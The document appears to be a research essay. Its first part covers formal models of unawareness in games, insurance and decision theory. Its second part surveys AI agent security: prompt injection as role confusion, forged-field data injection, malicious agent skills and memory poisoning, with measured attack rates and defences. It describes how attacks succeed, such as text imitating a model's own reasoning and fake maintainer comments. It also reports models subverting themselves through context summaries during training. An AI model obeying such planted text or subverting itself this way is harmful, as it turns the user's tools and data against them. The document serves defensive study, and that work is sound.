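*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2005) avoids the result by using a family of state spaces, some richer than others. The firm example needs four spaces. The richest describes both the lawsuit and the innovation, two others each describe only one of them, and the poorest describes neither. We map each state in a richer space to a state in a poorer one by deleting whatever the poorer space cannot express. Whatever the true state, the owner considers only the states "lawsuit" and "no lawsuit" possible, and in both of these the buyer's thoughts lie in the poorest space. The owner therefore knows that the buyer is unaware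 of the lawsuit, but wrongly believes that the buyer has nothing else in mind.

This blocks the last step of the proof. "There will be a flood or there won't" is now true only in spaces that can express it. Someone whose space leaves out floods does not know that the statement is true, but she can still know every such truth about things she can conceive of.

Some theorists think the standard approach can still work. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) argues that ordinary state spaces describe attention and conceivability at least as well as current alternatives. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) keeps a single space but makes its states partial descriptions of the world, so an agent can be aware of a coarse description and unaware of a finer one. The dispute is about which assumption to give up. In all of these models, the analyst can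 describe more than the agent can, and in practice an opponent may be able to as well.

### When the other side has thought of more

*Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) begins with a small game. Player A can stop, in which case both players get 1, or pass the move to B. B then has two options: the first gives A 0 and B 2, and the second gives A 2 and B 3. If A knows both options, she passes, because B will choose the second, which is better for both of them. If A has never thought of the second option, she expects to get 0 from passing, so she stops.

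The usual solution of a game is a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best reply to the others' strategies. A cannot reply to a move she cannot conceive of, so Halpern and Rêgo give each player their own version of the game. In a generalized Nash equilibrium, every strategy is a best reply within the version that the player believes in. Halpern and Rêgo prove that such an equilibrium always exists. A strategy is usually a plan for everything that might happen in a game, but here it covers only the version the player believes in, because nobody can plan for discovering a move they have not thought of.

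The model also covers doubts about what the other player has thought of. If A knows about the good option but believes there is a probability *p* that B has overlooked it, she expects 2(1 − *p*) from passing. Stopping gives her 1, so passing is better only if *p* is below one half.

In this game B would gain by telling A about the hidden option. But suppose the option A knows about gives both players 2, and the hidden one gives A nothing and B 3. A expects 2 from passing and 1 from stopping, so A passes and ends up with nothing. B gains by keeping quiet, because A would have stopped if B had mentioned the hidden option, and B would have got only 1.

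Insurance shows what such silence can cost. A buyer who has never thought of floods takes out a policy against fire and theft, the only dangers to her house that she can think of, and believes that her cover is complete. If the chance of a flood during the policy's term is 5% and a flood would cost her 100,000, then the expected loss she has no cover for is

0.05 × 100,000 = 5,000

A buyer who had thought of floods but put the chance at 1% would count an expected loss of 1,000 and could ask for a quote. The unaware buyer counts no loss from floods, and 19 times out of 20 there is no flood to show her the mistake. If someone could cause the flood and would gain by it, she would have to plan for a loss closer to the full 100,000.

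The insurer does not receive the 5,000, because it neither provides flood cover nor charges for it. Whether it does better by staying silent therefore depends on what the buyer would believe after it mentioned floods. If she then put the chance of a flood at 5%, she would pay at least 5,000 more for flood cover, and probably somewhat more to be rid of the risk, so the insurer would profit by telling her. If she put it at 2%, she might pay 2,500. The insurer would lose money by selling cover at that price, so it would gain nothing by mentioning floods.

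*Incorporating Unawareness into Contract Theory* (Filiz-Ozbay, 2011) makes these beliefs part of the equilibrium. A contract that mentions a new danger makes the buyer aware of it but does not give its probability. She must assign one herself, wherever possible one at which the insurer expects no loss on the offer. Filiz-Ozbay proves that there is always an equilibrium in which the insurer mentions nothing new.

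An insurer can also profit by disclosing a risk. In one of Filiz-Ozbay's examples, a good worth 1,000 will suffer damage of either 100, with probability 99%, or 900, with probability 1%. The buyer is aware only of the smaller damage. If the insurer doesn't mention the larger one, it charges 100 and pays out 99 on average, for a profit of 1. In another equilibrium, the insurer mentions the larger damage and the buyer concludes that it is 99% likely. She then pays 895.96 for cover that costs the insurer 108 on average.

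A more careful buyer would ask why the insurer had told her about the larger damage. If it really were 99% likely, the insurer would have expected to earn 99 by hiding it and only 3.96 by insuring it. Filiz-Ozbay therefore also considers a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which the offer has to make sense to the buyer given her new beliefs. This rules out the frightening offer but still allows equilibria in which the insurer stays silent, and in some cases it rules out every contract that mentions everything.

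A clause excluding anything the policy does not mention would not protect the buyer. If the policy covers everything she has thought of, she will conclude that the clause excludes nothing.

A buyer is more likely to learn of a hidden danger when insurers compete. If several insurers all know about the danger, there is an equilibrium in which each tells her about every kind of damage and offers full cover at no profit. If the hidden damage is severe enough relative to the damage she already knows about, every symmetric equilibrium makes her aware of something new, because an insurer can win her business by telling her what the others left out. This result depends on a rival who profits by informing her, and rival burglars who know about the same unlocked window have no such reason to tell the owner.

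von Thadden and Zhao (2012), in *Incentives for Unaware Agents*, ask when an employer should point out to employees that they can choose how hard to work. An employee who has not thought about it works at her habitual level for a flat wage. Once she is aware of the choice, the employer can ask for a different level but has to offer bonuses to get it. It therefore pays to say nothing if her habits are close to what the employer wants, and to speak up if she is far too lazy or far too diligent.

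If the employer cannot tell who is aware, the answer also depends on how many are. Aware employees will take the flat wage and slack off. The employer tolerates this when they are few, but above a certain share it is usually better to tell everyone and pay for performance. The employer thus gains most from silence where unawareness is most common, which helps to preserve that unawareness. Von Thadden and Zhao say that exploitation is not at issue in their model, since the employees are unaware only of their own options. But the incentive to stay silent can also work against the unaware party. *Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies* considers an investor who relies on an expert. The more the investor is unaware of, the more projects she tends to leave to the expert, which gives the expert more reason to keep her unaware.

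In *Solution Concepts of Principal-Agent Models with Unawareness of Actions* (2013), an unaware party may still reject a contract because it looks too good to be true. She doesn't need to know what the catch is, but she needs some idea of what a normal offer looks like, so a careful adversary will make an offer that looks normal.

### Reserving belief for the unforeseen

The agents described so far assume their own model is complete. A more prudent agent knows there are probably things she has not thought of. Halpern and Rêgo represent this with a "virtual move", an option that a player believes her opponent has but that she cannot describe. She assigns it the payoffs she expects to follow, much as a chess program searches some moves ahead and then estimates how good the position is. This awareness can change her decisions. For example, a country that suspects its enemy of having some unknown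 weapon may be more willing to make peace, and someone who expects to learn of new options may put off a decision.

Karni and Vierø (2016) take a similar approach to individual choice. Their decision maker has a degree of belief that she will discover unknown consequences, and she assigns a utility to consequences that she cannot describe and that may not exist.

Ordinary Bayesian updating cannot fit an unforeseen event into an agent's beliefs, because it only redistributes probability among possibilities already in the model. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) proposes that, in such cases, the possibilities she already knew about keep their relative likelihoods. Schipper illustrates this rule with an urn. An agent expects a red ball with probability 1/2, a blue one with probability 1/4 and some new colour with probability 1/4. Then she draws a green ball. Red must remain twice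 as likely as blue, so she might keep both probabilities the same and divide the remaining 1/4 between green and colours still unseen, for example as 1/16 and 3/16.

The rule does not specify how to divide that quarter. It implies that hearing about floods should not change how likely the homeowner thinks fire is compared with theft, but it gives her no probability for a flood.

Schipper also doubts that the agent should trust the old ratios so much, since she formed them with a model that has just proved incomplete. He shows that even a small doubt can change them. Suppose an agent is 90% confident that two events are equally likely and 10% confident that one is twice as likely as the other, and she always acts on the single belief she trusts most. If she then becomes aware of something new, and there are ten equally good ways to extend the favoured belief but only one way to extend its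 rival, each of the ten gets 9% and the rival keeps its 10%. She now acts on the rival, although the extensions of the favoured belief still total 90%. An agent who averaged over all her beliefs would not switch like this.

An agent that learns of an adversary has a better reason to abandon the old probability ratios, because a failure that rarely happens by accident, such as a calendar invitation that contains orders for an AI agent, may be easy for the adversary to cause. Reverse Bayesianism, which preserves those ratios, is therefore much better suited to discovering a new possibility, such as another colour of ball in an urn, than to discovering that someone is choosing the outcome.

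A catch-all does not identify what might go wrong, even if its probability is well behaved. Suppose the homeowner reserves a 5% chance for "some other disaster that costs 100,000". Her estimate of the expected loss is now right, and she has a reason to save money. But she has no reason to move her valuables upstairs, which would help in a flood but might be a mistake in a fire.

### Choosing for the worst case

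An agent can keep a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, instead of settling on one distribution and reserving some of its probability for the unknown. For each action, the agent works out the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set, then takes the action for which this minimum is highest. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) notes that this rule, called maxmin choice, follows from natural axioms about preferences.

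Vanessa Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gives a simple case. A bet pays 100 if a ball drawn from an urn is red, and nobody knows the mixture of colours in the urn. If the agent's set allows any probability of red from *q*min to *q*max, she accepts the bet at a price *p* only if

100 × *q*min ≥ *p*

If her probabilities range from 0.3 to 0.7, she will pay at most 30 for a bet on either colour. A Bayesian who treats the two colours alike would pay up to 50. In experiments, people often behave more like the maxmin agent, preferring bets on an urn that they know to be half red.

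Since 2020, Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed infra-Bayesianism, which extends this kind of choice to agents that learn. An ordinary Bayesian learner compares hypotheses that each assign a probability to everything the learner might observe, but the real world may be too complicated to match any of them. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open.

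Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes an extreme example. Each hypothesis pairs every situation with one recommended action, and predicts that if the agent takes it, the reward plus a score for the next situation will on average be at least a certain amount. The hypothesis makes no prediction about any other action. It can therefore be true and useful even if nobody has listed what might go wrong. A policy that pays for any damage, whatever the cause, would give the homeowner this kind of guarantee. It would cover floods even if she had never thought of them.

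*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports that infra-Bayesian agents have better worst-case performance than ordinary reinforcement learning agents.

Maxmin choice has a weakness in that its results depend heavily on how wide the set of distributions is. If the range for the red ball runs from 0 to 1, the agent will not pay anything for a bet on either colour. If an AI agent's set included a distribution under which every email was a disastrous forgery, the agent would never open one. If doing nothing could also end in disaster under some distribution in the set, all its actions would have the same worst case, and the rule would give no reason to prefer any of them. Someone therefore has to decide which possibilities to leave out to make the set narrow enough to allow action.

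An agent can narrow the set by learning. In a bandit problem, a learner chooses repeatedly among options and sees the reward from each choice. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* studies a robust version, in which an adversary can pick any distribution from a credal set and the learner has to find out what the set is. The learner is judged against the worst-case value of the true hypothesis, which is an easier standard than matching the best hypothesis in hindsight.

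One special case is a "smoothed" adversary, who cannot concentrate too much probability on a few outcomes. An attacker who can write the exact input that a program mishandles has no such limit, so a set that allows for this attacker has to be wider. Learning also takes repeated trials, with losses the learner can recover from. The homeowner may not get the thousands of trials that a bandit learner might, because she could lose her house in the first flood.

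## The assumption that retrieved text is not an instruction

Someone who asks an AI agent to summarize a web page expects the agent to treat the page as text to summarize. If the page contains an instruction, the agent may mention it in the summary but should not follow it. In an instruction injection, an attacker gets the agent to violate this expectation by writing text that the agent retrieves and then treats as an instruction.

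### From a request to a diverted tool call

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested attacks of this kind on an agent that could run commands on a computer. The computer held a file of the kind programs use to store passwords and keys. The user asked only for a summary of a web page, but the page contained a hidden command, made to look as if it came from the user, to send the file to an outside server.

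The agent fetches the page, and the harness adds it to the context as tool output. The model therefore receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the attacker's text as one sequence of tokens. If the attack succeeds, the model outputs a tool call with a command that uploads the file, instead of a summary. The harness runs the command because the call has the right form and the user gave the agent permission to run commands.

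In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) assume that the agent, its tools and the websites it visits all work as designed. The attacker cannot change the developer's instructions or the user's request, and only has to write something that the agent will read later, such as a product review or an email.

The damage can go beyond a stolen file, and it can come much later. Ye and colleagues mention a 2025 demonstration in which an email invitation let attackers locate their target, steal data and turn on a boiler. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document from a routine web search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks afterwards.

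Choi and colleagues express a successful instruction injection as an approximate equation:

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I ‖ D_A, (D_T, D_U))

Here I is the instruction, D_T is data that the tool generates, such as the page's address, and D_U is data that outsiders can write, such as the page's text. D_A is the attacker's text, and ‖ joins two texts. The left side describes the actual attack, in which the attacker added text to the page, while the right side describes a hypothetical case where the same text is part of the instruction. When the attack works, the model's output is almost the same in both.

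The equation also implies that anyone who can add to the instruction can use every tool the agent has. David C therefore advises designers to imagine the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

### Why the assumption went unstated

Anyone who opens a letter in a word processor assumes that the program will not carry out instructions written in the letter. This assumption goes unstated because computers normally keep data separate from commands. Processors can mark regions of memory as non-executable, and Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* that all major operating systems have had such protection for more than 20 years.

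When the separation between instructions and data fails in ordinary software, engineers treat the failure as a bug and try to restore the separation. The best-known example is SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases, and a carelessly written website may build a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form. A visitor can then type punctuation that ends the data early, so the database reads the rest of the entry as part of the command. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterized query, which leaves a slot for the visitor's text. The database never interprets anything in that slot as a command.

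The name "prompt injection" follows this older usage. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, coined it in 2022, according to VentureBeat. Developers were putting their own instructions and other people's text into a single prompt and trusting the response as if the model had kept the two apart. In 2023 Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form, in which the attacker plants text that an application retrieves, without ever communicating with the model directly. Zverev and colleagues credit them with introducing the problem but say they did not measure it. Two members of Greshake's team, Sahar Abdelnabi and Mario Fritz, later worked with Zverev to measure it.

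David C argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection has become dangerous. He concedes that the two look alike, since in both cases data can act as an instruction. For example, an applicant can hide a line in their CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve it. But a database engine executes instructions and stores data, so a parameterized query enforces a distinction that the engine already makes. Training a language model to favour instructions, or marking some of its input as data, is an attempt to add a distinction that the model lacks. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is.

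He prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, the security term for a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". The analogy matters because a developer who has SQL injection in mind may buy a product that promises to stop injections, or block known phrases, even though an attacker can reword a command endlessly. A developer who expects some attacks to succeed will instead limit what the agent can do.

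David C also fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection. That attack was first described in the 1990s but peaked around 2010, by which time many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. Safer defaults made it rare only after a decade of breaches.

His account of how current models work is right, but it doesn't rule out a better future model. Parameterized queries exist because someone built a separate path for data, and Zverev and colleagues suspect that language models also need a new architecture rather than repairs after training. A separate path would help a model less than it helps a database, because a database can store a visitor's text without interpreting it, but a model has to interpret a page to summarize it. The new architecture would have to let the page affect the content of the summary but not what the model does next.

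### Measuring the separation of instructions and data

An AI agent can follow instructions in retrieved text even when its developer has told it not to. Zverev and colleagues simulated an email assistant with Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, and told it never to act on requests in the emails it was summarizing. In one email, Daniel wrote to the user about a team event and asked for a reply with the subject "Confirm". The assistant sent the reply, though Daniel was not attempting an attack and his request was meant for the user. The model received the developer's rule as more text in the same stream as the email.

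To measure how well a model keeps the two apart, Zverev and colleagues consider a model *g* with one input for instructions and another for data. They take a task *s*, some data *d* and a probe *x*, which is a short request of its own, and compare what the model does when the probe is in the data with what it does when the probe is in the instruction:

sep(g) = E[ dist( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

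The function dist measures how different the two distributions of outputs are, and E is the average over many combinations of task, data and probe. If a model just joins its two inputs together, the position of the probe makes no difference and the score is zero. If it never follows instructions in the data, the score should be high. The two outputs in this formula correspond to the two sides of the equation for a successful injection, so an injection succeeds when the distance is close to zero.

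Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because a model has far too many possible outputs. Zverev and colleagues therefore estimate it with probes, which are requests whose answers are easy to detect in the output. In one case, the task is to classify a sentence about a product launch as positive or negative, and the data also contains a request for the name of a group of crows. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the request. The practical score is the percentage of probes that the model doesn't answer when they are in the data, out of those it answers when they are in the instruction.

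Zverev and colleagues ran 9,160 cases on nine models of the time. Without special precautions, scores ranged from 13% for a version of Phi-3 to 73% for Gemma-2B, a very small model from Google. GPT-4 scored 21%. The more capable models in a family tended to do worse. The researchers suggest that small models struggle to do two things at once, whereas larger ones can judge the sentence and also answer the question about crows.

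They then tried several remedies. For the seven models other than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the averages were:

| Remedy | Separation | Probes answered when in the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 67.8% |
| Best of several written prompts | 52.6% | 62.3% |
| Prompt found by automatic search | 44.7% | 69.9% |
| Further training | 95.5% | 50.0% |

After further training, the models almost stopped answering probes in the data, but they also answered only half of the probes in the instruction. They seem to have partly learned to ignore additional requests wherever they appeared. With a suitable prompt, GPT-4 avoided this trade-off. Its separation rose to 95%, and it answered 97% of the probes in the instruction, but it may have had an advantage because it had helped generate the test cases.

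The low scores without precautions are a somewhat unfair measure of the models. None had a separate input for data, so Zverev and colleagues put the data where a user's message normally goes, and chat models learn to do what users ask.

The high scores are also less reassuring than they look. Even with the best prompt, GPT-4 obeyed hundreds of probes in the data, though nobody had designed them to defeat it. An average over harmless questions, like a test on random inputs, estimates how often accidents like Daniel's will happen, but it doesn't measure how easily an attacker can find a wording that works.

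### How a model judges who is speaking

Developers now train models to respect the role labels in the context, which mark text as system instructions, user text, tool output, the model's own reasoning or its answers. The aim is for the model to obey the user and treat tool output only as information. A model trained this way might resist an injection because it detects that the command is in tool output and ignores it, however it is worded. Or it might recognize the wording from its training, where requests to upload files of secrets were a common attack. In that case, a sufficiently unfamiliar attack will get through.

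Ye and colleagues looked inside several models to find out which it was. They put the same passages of ordinary web text inside each of the five kinds of tag, then trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags.

Ye and colleagues then applied the classifier to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. For the model's own reasoning, the classifier gave the reasoning role an average probability of 85%. This figure was 83% when they removed all the tags and 85% when they labelled the whole conversation as user text. The way the text was written determined the result, and the tags made almost no difference.

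In a further test that more closely resembled an injection, what users had written in 200 real conversations was relabelled as tool output. Across four models, the classifiers still gave the user role an average probability of 76% to 88%, and tool output never got more than 20%. In these models, the style of the text, which an attacker controls, mattered much more than the tags set by the harness.

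Ye and colleagues call this role confusion, and they tested whether it predicts successful attacks. They inserted the same file-upload command into web pages with 212 different framings and measured how strongly the model represented the command as user text. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where this measure was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest. Framings that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the total but accounted for the entire top 5% on the measure.

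The command was always the same, so its familiarity cannot explain the difference. Role confusion is a more likely explanation than some effect of the framing unrelated to roles, because the measure also predicted success among framings that claimed the same role.

In another experiment, the planted text imitated the target model's own reasoning, which a model has learned to act on. Against the agent that summarized web pages, ordinary injections succeeded in 26% of attempts with gpt-oss-20b and 0% to 2% with the other models. Injections that imitated the model's reasoning succeeded in 56% to 70%. In a related test with harmful chat requests, Ye and colleagues rewrote the imitated reasoning in a different style but kept its argument, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones.

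They conclude that these models had resisted ordinary injections by recognizing them. In effect, such a model has a list of things that could be wrong with a page and treats anything not on it as harmless. More training makes the list longer, but it also makes the model more likely to treat legitimate requests as attacks. A model trained to be wary of uploads, for example, may refuse one that the user wants.

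Role confusion also limits how well a developer's written warning can work. Ye and colleagues found that the further a passage is from the start of the context, the less the model represents it as system text, and that adding system tags does not help. A rule against obeying web pages may therefore be less effective if it comes at the end of a long set of instructions.

The classifiers require access to a model's internals, so Ye and colleagues used them only on four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Larger or newer models may represent roles more accurately. Test results alone cannot show whether they do, because a model that merely recognizes more known attacks would also do better on tests.

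### Attack rates in 2026

Test results have improved. On InjecAgent, a test suite from 2024, an agent built on GPT-4 was vulnerable 24% to 47% of the time, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026). In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Digital Applied (2026) cites the system card, Anthropic's published account of its tests, as reporting that attackers who adapted to the model's defences succeeded against coding agents 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark by Gray Swan, an outside company.

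The models that followed did at least as well. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the September system card, notes another improvement against indirect injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released later that month, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on all its injection tests. But it also says that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances.

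Agents mainly face attacks that arrive through tools and external content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 failed more often against these attacks than against attacks made directly through the chat, where its failure rate was low.

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that the card played this down under a reassuring headline. This seems to contradict the Gray Swan benchmark results, but both could be true if they refer to different tests. When Li, Fung and colleagues ran twelve models on four safety benchmarks, the rankings hardly agreed, scoring 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). However, the four benchmarks covered three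 kinds of risk, so this doesn't show that two tests of prompt injection would disagree as much.

A success rate also means little without the number of attempts behind it. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's own system card showed persistent attackers breaching the defences of Claude Opus 4.6 more than half the time. Even a very low rate per attempt can lead to a result like that. If an attack works in 0.4% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 200 succeeds is

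1 − 0.996^200 ≈ 0.55

Real attempts are not independent. A wording that fails once may fail every time, which helps the defender, but the attacker can learn from each failure. The attacker can also target many victims at once. If 10,000 agents read the same planted comment and 0.4% of them obey it, that one comment works on 40 agents.

Benchmarks with a fixed set of attacks make models look safest, because developers can train their models on similar attacks. Ye and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which human testers routinely achieved a 100% success rate against models with nearly perfect benchmark scores. Results for software defences around the model also need caution. Choi and colleagues found that instruction injection succeeded only 0.0% to 0.7% of the time against the best of these, but the same defences did much worse against text that posed as trusted data instead of as an instruction.

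Vendors have sometimes left users to deal with the attacks that still succeed. When Anthropic released Cowork, an agent for office work, it told users to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". VentureBeat quotes Willison's objection that it is unfair to ask this of people who are not programmers. The user would have to notice an attack that the model had missed, often while doing something else.

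### Text that is supposed to guide the agent

The assumption that retrieved text is not an instruction is also often false when no attacker is involved, because agents retrieve many texts in order to follow them.

Agent skills are the clearest example of retrieved text that an agent is meant to follow. A skill is a folder containing a file of plain-language instructions and sometimes scripts for the agent to run. The agent loads the folder when it seems relevant to a task. A skill for PDF files may include an instruction to run a certain script whenever the user wants text from a PDF. An agent that treated the file purely as data could describe the skill but not use it. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and several dozen products have adopted it (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Secure Agent Skills*).

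Earlier ways of extending a model kept instructions and data further apart. ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI introduced in 2023, had to declare their operations in a fixed format, could perform only those operations and went through a review before publication. OpenAI shut them down in April 2024. Few people had used them, partly because writing a plugin required programming and partly because the format could not express a procedure with many steps. The Model Context Protocol, a standard from late 2024 for connecting models to outside tools, kept a partial boundary, since the model still calls operations with defined parameters. Skills removed both the boundary and the need to program. Developers gave up a fairly strong separation because free text that the agent would follow was more useful.

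This has made skills attractive to attackers. The major marketplaces, which together offer hundreds of thousands of skills, do not require a security review. Li, Wu and colleagues report that a scan of 42,447 skills, published in January 2026, found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them, though a vulnerability may be an honest mistake. In February 2026, attackers compromised at least 1,184 skills in one marketplace to steal passwords and keys. Another campaign in July reached more than 1.7 million installations before it was disrupted.

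One can preserve the distinction between instructions and data by counting a skill as part of the instruction, because the user chose to install it, and only web pages, emails and similar text as data. This assumes that users know what a skill contains when they install it, but few will read every file. In a December 2025 demonstration, security researchers used a skill to run working ransomware, which locks files and demands money. Once the user had approved the skill, it could read and write files, download code and open network connections without asking again.

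Tool descriptions raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. A server that offers tools to an agent also supplies the text explaining when and how to use them, and the agent has to follow this text to use the tools correctly. Chu warns that a malicious server can hide other instructions in its descriptions, and that the agent cannot tell such a server from a legitimate one.

An agent may even have to take instructions from text it wrote itself. During a long task, it can run out of room in its context and have to continue from a summary it writes, which must say what to do next. Willison (2026) describes a report in which OpenAI caught some of its models, during training, deliberately subverting themselves through these summaries, which no outsider had touched. He calls the result a self-generated prompt injection.

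Replies from other people may be the most common case. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a time that suits a colleague and book a room. The colleague emails back that Thursday at three is best and the small room will do. Both remarks should change what the agent does, even though they are retrieved text. An agent with perfect separation in Zverev and colleagues' sense might report them without booking anything. If the colleague also asked for the user's salary records, the agent should ignore that request, although it came in the same email.

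The same reasoning applies to Daniel's request for a confirmation. The assistant was wrong to reply because the user had asked only for a summary. If the user had told it to answer simple requests from the team, the same reply would have been right. Whether the agent should act on an email depends on who wrote it and on delegation, meaning what the user has authorized the agent to do on their behalf. The agent usually learns both from other text in its context, such as a sender's name or a record of the user's approval, and an attacker may be able to forge that text too.

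## Assumptions about who sent a message and what was approved

Suppose a developer has solved instruction injection, so that an agent never obeys orders in retrieved text. A user asks this agent to pay every invoice that her accountant has forwarded. To do this, the agent must still rely on some of the information in her emails, including the sender's name. If an attacker can make an invoice appear to come from the accountant, the agent will pay it while following the user's instructions.

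Choi and colleagues use the term "agent data injection" for attacks that disguise text as trusted data, such as a sender's name, rather than as an instruction.

### How a model misreads where a field ends

An email tool returns each email as a record with named fields. The mail service fills in some fields, such as the sender's address, and whoever wrote the email controls the subject and body. Choi and colleagues call the fields filled in by the service trusted data and those controlled by the writer untrusted data. The attacker doesn't tamper with the service, so the real sender field is always correct.

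When a tool returns an email, punctuation such as quotation marks and brackets shows where each field ends. An attacker can write an email body that imitates the end of that email and the start of another, with an invented sender. The model may then read this one email as two, the second of which seems to come from somebody the user trusts.

Conventional programs prevent this by escaping, which means putting a mark before each special character in an outsider's text so that it is later read as plain text. Escaping works because a parser, the program that splits a record into fields, follows exact rules. A language model infers the fields from how the text looks, and it often mistook escaped quotation marks for real ones. With GPT-5.2, the attack succeeded in 36% to 43% of attempts whichever characters the researchers used, including some that never separate fields in that format. Whether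 the fake record was complete mattered more. Across six models, complete fakes succeeded in 31% to 43% of attempts and incomplete ones in 12% to 20%.

The formal description differs from that of instruction injection in one place. I is again the instruction, D_T the trusted data, D_U the untrusted data and D_A the attacker's text:

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U))

The left side is the same as before, since the attacker can still write only in the untrusted fields. On the right side, the attacker's text, D_A, is now part of the trusted data, D_T, whereas in an instruction injection it is part of I. A defence that keeps the attacker's text out of I therefore does not keep it out of D_T.

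Choi and colleagues demonstrated the attack on commercial products. In one case, a developer asks a coding agent to read a public discussion of an error and apply the fix that the project's maintainer recommends. Anyone can comment there, so a stranger posts a comment containing text that looks like a separate comment by the maintainer. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all mistook the fake comment for the maintainer's and proposed to run the stranger's command on the developer's computer. They asked the developer for approval first, but described the command as the maintainer's fix, so the developer had little reason to refuse.

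This developer explicitly asked the agent to use only the maintainer's fix, and the agent tried to comply. But the developer also assumed, without saying so, that the model would read the author's name from the right place.

The same three agents also merged malicious code without reading it, because its description included a fake tool call record that made it look as if the agent had already inspected the code. In web browsers, a planted product review could make an agent click "Buy Now" when it meant to load more reviews. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, resisted this attack because it labels page elements with random codes that an attacker can't predict.

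### Defences that watch the wrong boundary

To compare defences, Choi and colleagues added 108 data injections to the AgentDojo test suite. They also ran its 935 existing instruction injections. The agent used GPT-5.2, which resisted nearly all of the instruction injections even without further protection. The data injections did far better:

| Defence | Data injections that succeeded |
|---|---|
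| Only the model's own training | 49.1% |
| Filter that scans incoming text | 50.0% |
| Second model that reviews the agent's actions | 45.4% |
| Plan made before reading any data | 40.7% |
| Random codes in field names | 28.7% |
| Rules restricting each tool call | 22.2% |
| Strict tracking of where data came from | 0.0% |

The filter caught none of the 108 data injections, which contain no instructions for it to recognize. The reviewing model let 94 of them through and referred 14 to a human, but it gave the right reason for only one. It was meant to detect when an agent stops doing what the user asked, and these agents were still doing what the user asked.

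Random codes in field names make it hard to fake a particular field, since the attacker doesn't know the right code. But an attacker can still add a false item to a list that the agent processes as a whole. An agent adding up a month's transactions would include the false one, even if its fields had the wrong code or none.

Strict tracking stopped every attack but reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%. Restricting the tool calls kept that share at 81.4% but let through more than a fifth of the attacks.

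The contrast between the two kinds of injection is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the instruction injections came from a collection public since 2024, whereas the data injections were new to the models' developers. Training on data injections should lower their success rate too, but it may only teach models to recognize the familiar versions, as Ye and colleagues found with instruction injections.

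### False memories

Many agents keep notes from one conversation to the next. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets an agent to store something false, which the agent later treats as its own knowledge. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) explains that agents build their memories from web pages, emails and tool results, but that current systems have no robust way to record provenance (where text came from and who wrote it). An attacker has to succeed only once, because the false note stays in memory even when the original page or email is no longer in the context.

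Ordinary businesses already hide instructions to AI assistants behind links such as "Summarize with AI" buttons. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The prompts told the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, or something similar. How well they worked varied between assistants and over time.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid text in documents to make assistants store false facts about the user. When the facts concerned preferences or beliefs, GPT-5.5 stored them in 99.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64.2%. If an assistant retrieved a false memory during a related task that involved tools, it acted on that memory 60% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 6% to 17% for unrelated tasks. When told not to form memories from such text, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped completely,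 but GPT-5.5 still stored 94.6% of the false preferences and beliefs.

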